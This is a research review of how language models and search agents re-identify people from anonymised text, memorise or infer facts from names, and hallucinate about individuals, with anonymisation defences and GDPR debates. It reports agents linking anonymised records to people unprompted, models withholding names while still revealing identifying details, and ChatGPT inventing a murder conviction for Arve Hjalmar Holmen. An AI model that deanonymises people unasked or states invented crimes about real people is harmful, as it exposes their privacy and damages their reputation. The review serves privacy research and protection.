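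The models did much better on 10,000 Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. For 71% of them, at least one of GPT-4's five guesses shared some part of the person's name. This is a generous rule, since any George would count as correct for George Orwell. The researchers also published a score that combines this rate with the rate for surnames:

combined score = 0.35 × share with any part right + 0.65 × share with the surname right

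GPT-4's combined score was 0.65, which means it got the surname right for about 62% of the biographies. For about 9% more, bringing the total to 71%, it found only another part of the name, such as the given name, which would rarely identify anyone.

People with long Wikipedia biographies are better known than most people in court cases. The researchers matched seven of the rulings to people by hand, using newspaper reports, to find out whether the rulings could be linked to anyone at all. No model named any of the seven people from the ruling alone. When the researchers supplied the news articles, GPT-4 named five, but only one in full. The researchers concluded that the risk was minimal for the vast majority of rulings "for now". Models can now find such articles themselves.

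### Agents that search the web

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, over several steps. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each user's posts and asked an agent who the user was. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at one to four dollars per user.

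They also tested the agent on partly redacted transcripts that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had published after interviewing scientists about their use of AI. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

In a further experiment, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's Hacker News account. Their method found 68% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and still found 55% among 89,000, with a threshold at which 90% of its answers were right. Even in a set that large, a combination of details can single out one person where a single clue could not. Combining details also helped when the researchers matched two sets of posts by the same Reddit user, based on the films discussed in them. At the same threshold, the method found 3% of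 users whose two sets had one film in common, and 48% of those whose sets shared ten or more.

Agents may also identify people without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked anonymised records to individuals during ordinary tasks, and did so more often when asked to.

### What a model recalls and what it looks up

An agent with a search engine may identify someone using what it learned in training or a web page it has just read. *AgentDoxx* separates these possibilities. For this study, a language model wrote 822 interviews about AI at work, each based on public facts about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. The researchers removed all personal names and then asked other models to identify the speaker.

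Without search, three open-weight models, which anyone can download, identified 15% to 28% of the people, while GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. With search, the five best setups identified 47% to 48%.

Only the results without search are direct evidence of memorisation, because the model then has to recall the missing name, as in name cloze. With search, a model that had never encountered the person could do just as well. The models had stored facts about the people, but could not have memorised the wording of the transcripts, which were new.

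Some of the successes with search also depended on recall. In 22% of all transcripts, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, searched for the right name before any result had shown it. In another 19%, it found the name through its search results. When the researchers repeated both groups without search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the people whose names it had proposed itself, compared with 25% of those whose names it had found online. GPT-5.6 Terra with high reasoning effort reached a similar total, but it got the name from search results several times as often as from recall.

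Stored knowledge can also reveal who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used 15,136 reviews that researchers wrote anonymously for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the names of who wrote each one had ever been public. From a single review, without search or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55% of the time. It could not have memorised the reviews, so it must have recognised the writers from what it had learned elsewhere. When the model was also given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

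The researchers also asked the model to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the writer of 76% of the reviews by people whose names it rated 3, and none of those by people whose names it rated 0.

Longer reasoning can help a model recall what it has memorised. When Desai and colleagues tested Reddit comments by users Claude Fable 5.2 had little knowledge of, its accuracy without search rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. This weakens one of Lermen and colleagues' arguments, which is that memorisation alone cannot explain their agents' success, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer.

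### Masked names and withheld names

Removing personal names left many people in *AgentDoxx* identifiable, so the researchers tried standard software that also masks other named entities, such as places and organisations. They applied it to 143 transcripts whose subjects at least one setup had identified. Average accuracy across 12 setups fell only from 75% to 62%. At least one setup still identified 85.3% of the people, and Kimi K3 identified that many by itself. The 85.3% does not apply to all interviewees, because the sample included only people a model had already identified.

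The software changed 0.42% of the characters. It looks for names, but a job described in ordinary words can be as distinctive as a name when combined with a project and the years it lasted.

In another test, the researchers told the models not to identify anyone. Average accuracy fell to 21.6%, but this drop overstates how well the instruction protected people. The models withheld a name in 989 of 1,716 answers. In 37% of those cases, the person's name had appeared in their search results, and in 58% the answer still described the person's distinguishing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name, yet the right name appeared in its search results for 62% of the transcripts. A name in the results does not prove that the model had identified that person, but without the privacy instruction, models gave the right answer in 91% of the cases in which the name appeared.

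Refusals also depend on how people access the model, even when its knowledge is the same. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Claude Fable 5.2 for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used an API.

### Are the test subjects unusually easy to find?

Researchers can score a guess only if they know the right answer, so they tend to study people who have made their identities public. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to LinkedIn may not care much about anonymity. In *AgentDoxx*, 57% of the subjects were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors, and all had disclosed details that also appeared online. The researchers warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population.

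A less selective sample suggests a much lower rate. *AgentDoxx* also ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, which cover many kinds of work. The paper accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 people, or 3.4%, but there was no answer key to confirm any of them.

In the main *AgentDoxx* test, the models confidently and correctly named an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors, which suggests that fame alone does not make someone easy to identify. A professor's employer, field and publications may fit only one person, whereas actors share their film credits with the rest of the cast. The actors' transcripts also contained relatively few of their known details, which may explain part of the difference.

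The choice of subjects affects how far one can trust a guess, too. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching record. Among those people, T is the share the method names correctly and W is the share it confuses with someone else. F is the share of people without a matching record whom it names anyway. Suppose T is 60% and both W and F are 2%. If everyone has a matching record, 97% of the names it gives are correct. This falls to 75% if one person in ten has a matching record, and to 23% if one in a hundred does.

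An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues estimate that, even if only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match, one of their simpler methods could find about 9% of the users who had one, with 90% of its answers correct. The objection about test subjects therefore implies that the headline rates are too high for most people, but people with distinctive public records remain at risk. Wrong answers can also harm people who have nothing to do with the text. In *AgentDoxx*, when models retrieved the right person but still answered incorrectly, 82% of those answers named another specific person.

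### Rewriting as protection

If ordinary details can identify people, protecting them means changing those details. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, each of which an earlier attack had linked to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Their method, AURA, uses a language model to find risky details and replace them with less specific ones, then checks what a reader could still infer. Three search agents tried to identify the people in each version.

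The researchers measured usefulness by pairing facts about the interviewee with findings from the interview and counting how many pairs a reader could still recover. The table gives the lowest and highest number of people that any of the three agents identified.

| Treatment | People identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking named entities | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
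| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, risky details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, weakest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA offers the best compromise in this test, but it loses about a quarter of the useful information, mostly details about who the interviewee was. Over 96% of the findings about what people did and thought survived, so the loss matters little to a researcher who wants only opinions, but more to one who wants to compare professions. Random word replacement has a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but at its strongest setting it left nothing useful.

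Some of the apparent protection may be due to chance, because the researchers chose interviews on which an attack had already succeeded, and a repeated attack can miss someone even if the text is unchanged. Li and colleagues also caution that their method may not protect against future models. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) treats the choice between privacy and usefulness as a risk assessment in which no single method suits every case.

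Replacing true details with false ones was less effective in *AgentDoxx*. It reduced average accuracy from 75% to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

Hiding a writer is a different task, because the clues include style as well as facts. Desai and colleagues had a model rewrite texts to disguise who wrote them. Accuracy in identifying the writers of one set of private peer reviews fell from about 41% to 15%, but Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on research papers fell only from 35% to 31%. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) matched anonymous chatbot conversations to earlier ones by the same users. Its method linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of about 30 programmers and for up to 10% of a larger group of general users, while wrongly finding a match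 for 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file. Rewriting the messages made almost no difference.

### Descriptions generated from a bare name

In all these experiments, the text contained clues from a real person's life or writing, whereas a prompt such as "Maria is a" contains none. The model's continuation can point to a real Maria only if it includes details about her, as when GPT-2 continued "Bernie is a" with Sanders's policies.

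A model can also produce details that match a real person by chance. If it invents a Maria who teaches chemistry in Seville, a real teacher may fit the description, and an agent with a search engine might identify her. That would not show that the model had stored anything about her. A true detail too specific to be a coincidence, in a text the model wrote without search, would be stronger evidence of memorisation.

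Such a result is most likely when most uses of a given name refer to one person, as with Sanders. Even if a model has stored facts about a private individual named Maria, her given name alone is unlikely to make it write about her. A user could add her surname and employer to the prompt, but the user would then have already identified her, and the model could only add other facts it had stored.

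## What models say about a person from the name alone

A full name fits far fewer people than a given name does. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what models associate with full names by asking eight models about 50 personal attributes, from eye colour to criminal convictions. They then let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o produced for their own names.

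### How the audit works

The attributes come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each attribute, the researchers used up to five versions of a test sentence, such as "lives in" and "is based in" for residence, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. Outsiders cannot measure the probability a commercial chatbot assigns to a given sentence, so the researchers cut the last word down to two characters and asked the model for the corrected word. For Harry Potter, a test sentence might end with "residence is Ho", which the model could complete as "Hogwarts". They also tried 20 random beginnings as decoys, such as "Po" and "Wu". An attribute with one true answer and five sentences requires 5 × 21 = 105 prompts.

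A model may give the same answer whatever the name. To allow for this, the researchers ran the same prompts with the word "Person" in place of the name and subtracted the resulting probabilities. For models that reveal probabilities, including GPT-4o, an answer's score is

score = 0.95 × (times given / times the most frequent answer was given) + 0.05 × (average probability above the neutral baseline)

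The tool shows the leading answers' scores as percentages that add up to 100 and labels them "association strengths". Three of the commercial models do not provide probabilities, so for these the tool counts each answer as a vote.

The neutral baseline has little influence on this ranking. Suppose a model answers "brown" to 40 of the 105 prompts about someone's eyes and "blue" to 30. "Brown" is no more probable for this name than for "Person", so its second term is zero, while "blue" is 0.6 above the baseline. "Brown" still ranks first, with a score of 0.95 against 0.74 for "blue". The baseline has more effect on a separate confidence value, which is high when one answer clearly dominates.

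As controls, the researchers used 100 famous people for each attribute and 100 invented names. Confidence was consistently higher for the famous people, as expected if the models had stored facts about them. But the invented names combine given names and surnames from different origins. A Japanese given name with a Polish surname gives a model conflicting clues to language and nationality, which could lower its confidence even if it inferred everything from names. Invented people also have no true answers, so there are no first letters to serve as hints.

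The models' accuracy on famous people varied greatly by attribute. GPT-4o's precision was 0.99 for sex or gender, 0.92 for native language, 0.70 for place of birth, 0.37 for employer and 0.01 for net worth. The three small open models did much worse overall than the five commercial ones.

Staufer and Morehouse's main evidence of memorisation is that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83, when the chance of guessing a full date is below one in 35,000. But the prompts included the first two digits, and the method often shortens dates to their first part, so an answer could count as correct without being a full date. The appendix also lists a recall of 0.00 for both models, but a person has only one date of birth, so a correct answer should raise recall as well as precision. These figures are therefore poor evidence of memorisation, although large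 models can surely recall many celebrities' birthdays.

### What GPT-4o produced for ordinary people

The researchers used Prolific, a website for paid studies, to recruit 303 participants living in 19 EU countries. Each participant entered a full name, chose three attributes, typed in the true answers and then judged GPT-4o's answers. The model's top answer was right in 45% of cases.

The first 11 rows of the table list the attributes it got right at least 60% of the time. The remaining rows list some of the other attributes.

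| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Top answer correct | Participant had seen or put it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair colour | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Facial hair | 14 | 71% | 50% |
| Awards received | 3 | 67% | 67% |
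| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% | 73% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Place of education | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Sibling's name | 10 | 0% | 30% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

The 11 headline attributes include awards, which only three people checked, and the number of people the participant had killed. That number is presumably zero for nearly everyone, so a model can give the right answer without any data about the person.

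### Stored facts or good guesses

GPT-4o did well mainly on attributes that a stranger could guess from a name or from what is most common. A given name usually indicates sex, a surname often indicates language and citizenship, and "heterosexual" is the right answer for most people. If GPT-4o had stored these participants' personal data, it should also have done well on facts that are online and hard to guess. The best example in the table is occupation, which GPT-4o got right for only two of the participants who chose it, although most of them said the information was online.

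The participants' own assessments of their names also suggest that GPT-4o was inferring its answers rather than recalling them. It was right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% of the time for those who did not. Accuracy was similar for rare names (45.6%) and common names (50.0%), whereas memorisation should favour rare names, because a model can more easily link them to one person.

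Staufer and Morehouse argue that inference explains only part of GPT-4o's accuracy, because the model was right about 60.8% of the facts that participants had seen or put online and only 32.2% of the others. But the two groups contain different mixes of attributes. Sex is easy to guess and usually online, whereas few people publish their weight. If GPT-4o had been equally accurate on each attribute whether or not it was online, the difference in mix would still have produced about 54% and 39%, which is roughly half the gap. The rest could come from memorised data, or from other differences between people who publish such facts and people who do not.

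Their other argument is that GPT-4o's answers remained fairly accurate for blue eyes and other less common values, whereas a model that answered "brown" for everyone would be wrong about every blue-eyed person. This rules out always giving the most common answer, but not guessing from the name. A model could answer "blue" for Scandinavian names and "brown" for Portuguese ones, and be right fairly often in both cases. Brown is also the most common eye colour worldwide, but worldwide frequencies are a poor baseline for a sample of Europeans.

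The prompts also contained a hint, because the tool sent GPT-4o the first two characters of each participant's true answer. A blue-eyed person's prompts, for example, included "bl". Every textual decoy contained at least one vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" could appear only as the start of the true answer. The hint also narrows down native language. About a third of the participants came from Poland or Portugal, and "Po" leaves Polish and Portuguese as the obvious candidates. A surname will often show which is right.

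How much the hints helped is unclear. Only five of the 105 prompts contained the true beginning, and GPT-4o failed on height and date of birth even when given two digits. In a validation test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers compared their method with an earlier one that scores complete sentences and needs no hints. With their method, the share of test sentences about sex or gender that counted as memorised rose from 6% to 54%, while the share for place of birth fell from 77% to 42%.

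Repeating the user study without the true prefixes would remove this doubt. Researchers could also compare people who share a full name but have different eye colours. A model that relies on the name would have to give the same answer for all of them, and stored data would not help it choose between them unless the prompt identified the person.

Staufer and Morehouse accept that their baseline cannot separate memory from inference. They argue that the difference matters little to the people concerned, since the model attaches the statement to their name either way. This is reasonable for reputation, but the difference matters more for a remedy, because deleting every web page about a woman called Maria would not stop a model from inferring from her name that she is a woman.

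### Which people and projects models recognise

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) avoid much of this problem by giving no credit for facts a model could guess. They tested 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 4,685 people and things in 54 groups. In each prompt, they gave a name and a short description, such as a person's role, employer and field, asked what the model knew, and invited it to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the name. The models could not search the web.

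Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared each answer with a reference text. It counted a person as recognised only if the answer contained a specific, correct fact that did not follow from the prompt. Nationality and a general field of work did not count, and neither did a biography of someone else with the same name. The resulting score, called NameRank, is

NameRank = number of models that recognise the name / 36

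A score of 0.25 means nine models recognised the name. Invented people and projects scored 0.01 on average, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score.

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Named machine learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Researchers with 500 to 30,000 citations | 0.40 |
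| Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

If only about four of the 36 models recognise a typical olympiad gold medallist, very few would recognise an ordinary participant in an online survey. This is another reason to think that GPT-4o mostly guessed in the user study.

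Li and Shi conclude that recognition comes from named works that people write about rather than from medals or titles. In seven of ten pairs, models recognised a project more often than its creator. The open-source tool Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. The exceptions include the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who scored 0.86 while his project nanoGPT scored 0.78. Ten hand-picked pairs cannot establish a general rule, but the low scores of the people listed on the DeepSeek and GPT-5 reports also suggest that contributing to a famous project is not enough for models to recognise a person.

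The link between a project and its creator often appeared in only one direction. Every recognisable answer about Aman Sanger mentioned Cursor, the coding tool he co-founded, but no answer about Cursor mentioned him. A model given a description of the tool might therefore fail to recover his name. However, the prompt did not ask who made Cursor, so the models may have stored the fact without stating it. When Li and Shi added the project's name to prompts about 11 creators, the average score changed by only −0.01.

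The scores depend on the judge. On a shared sample of 538 answers, Gemini counted 57% as recognition and GPT-5.1 counted 42%, although both ranked the groups in the same order. Some comparisons also include few people. Computer science faculty in the United States scored 0.64 and those in China 0.33, but the figure for China covers only eight people. Citation counts explained about 22% of the variation between researchers, so most models may still fail to recognise a well-cited researcher.

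Recognition also depends on how many people share a name. Earlier work by Li, which the paper cites, found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames about half as often.

### Namesakes and invented records

A model that does not recognise a name can answer "unknown", but it often writes something anyway. About 128,000 of the answers in Li and Shi's study were not refusals, and 34% of these contained no fact that the judge accepted. Some repeated the prompt, while others described the wrong person or were made up. The most misleading were confident, invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names. Such a biography can fit the researcher's actual field, so a reader may have no reason to doubt it.

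If the user supplies only a name, the model may describe the most famous person with that name, as when GPT-2 continued "Donald" with "Trump". This is a problem when the user means someone else. If a person shares a full name with a convicted fraudster, the model could attribute the fraudster's conviction to them, and an employer who asked about them might not notice the mistake.

A model can also invent a person's record. *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint* (Davies, 2025) reports that a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* adds that the answer included a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. Holmen told the BBC that some people think "there is no smoke without fire", and that someone could read the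 answer and believe it.

The answer also gave the correct number and gender of his children and the name of his home town, according to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that it is unclear how the story came about. The model may have memorised the true details, or it may have guessed them by luck, since a Norwegian name narrows the choice of towns and many families have sons. Either way, they made the false claim more dangerous, because a neighbour could use them to confirm that the answer was about him.

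In NameRank, one specific, correct fact is enough for recognition, so an answer with the right home town and an invented murder could still count as a success.

In March 2025, the European privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf, and Holmen demanded a fine. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission was handling the complaint by October 2026.

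### True, inferred and false statements in EU law

The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. People can ask an organisation to give them access to their data, correct errors in it and, under certain conditions, erase it. There are exceptions, for instance where the public interest requires the data.

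In Staufer and Morehouse's study, 72% of participants wanted personal data that popular models generated about them to be erased or corrected. Yet they considered only 4% of GPT-4o's answers about them a privacy violation, and their most common reaction was neutral. This may be because they mostly chose to test harmless attributes. In an earlier survey of 155 EU residents, people worried most about their phone number, home address and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the study's participants chose to test their phone number or a medical condition.

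A correct statement about a named person, such as where a particular Maria works, is personal data even if it is already public. However, the right to erasure may not apply to it.

Staufer and Morehouse point out that the legal definition of personal data is broad enough to include inferred information if it relates to an identifiable person. A guess at someone's sexual orientation could therefore be personal data, and the GDPR gives information of this kind special protection. They propose a limited right to correct or erase answers that a model gives consistently, whether true or not, but no rights over guesses that change from one prompt to the next.

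Their own results show a problem with this test. When asked which hand someone used, several models consistently answered "ambidextrous", with high confidence and little accuracy. This is a default answer, like a default name in a model's stories, but a test based on consistency alone would count it as data about every person whose name someone typed in. The test would work better if it also required the answer to differ from the model's answer for people in general.

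The GDPR's principle of accuracy requires organisations to keep personal data correct, and noyb argues that ChatGPT's false answer about Holmen violated it. Jansen argues that whether an invented statement is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A crime story that uses Holmen's name at a user's request would be recognisable as fiction, but an answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" looks like a statement of fact.

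European authorities have also disagreed about whether a stored model, as opposed to a chatbot's output, contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that it does not, because a model consists of numbers that describe how tokens relate to one another and has no separate records about people. The authority therefore does not regard storing a model as processing personal data. On this view, people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output but not to the underlying model. Developers must still follow the GDPR when they use personal data for training.

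The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in an opinion of 17 December 2024. The Board says that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data or extract their personal data through queries.

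The results for famous people fit the Board's approach better than Hamburg's. NameRank shows that many models can state specific facts about researchers and founders without looking anything up. Like a model, a compressed file contains no readable names, but it still stores them if a program can recover them. The results for ordinary participants are weaker evidence, because inferring from a name that someone is a woman doesn't extract anything about her from the training data. The answer may still be personal data about her once the chatbot has written it.

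Holmen could challenge the output under either position, but changing the model would be harder. Staufer and Morehouse note that developers struggle to remove selected information from a model's parameters, and the murder story about Holmen may not be stored there at all. OpenAI could instead block answers about his name, but a simple block would also suppress true answers about anyone else with the same name.
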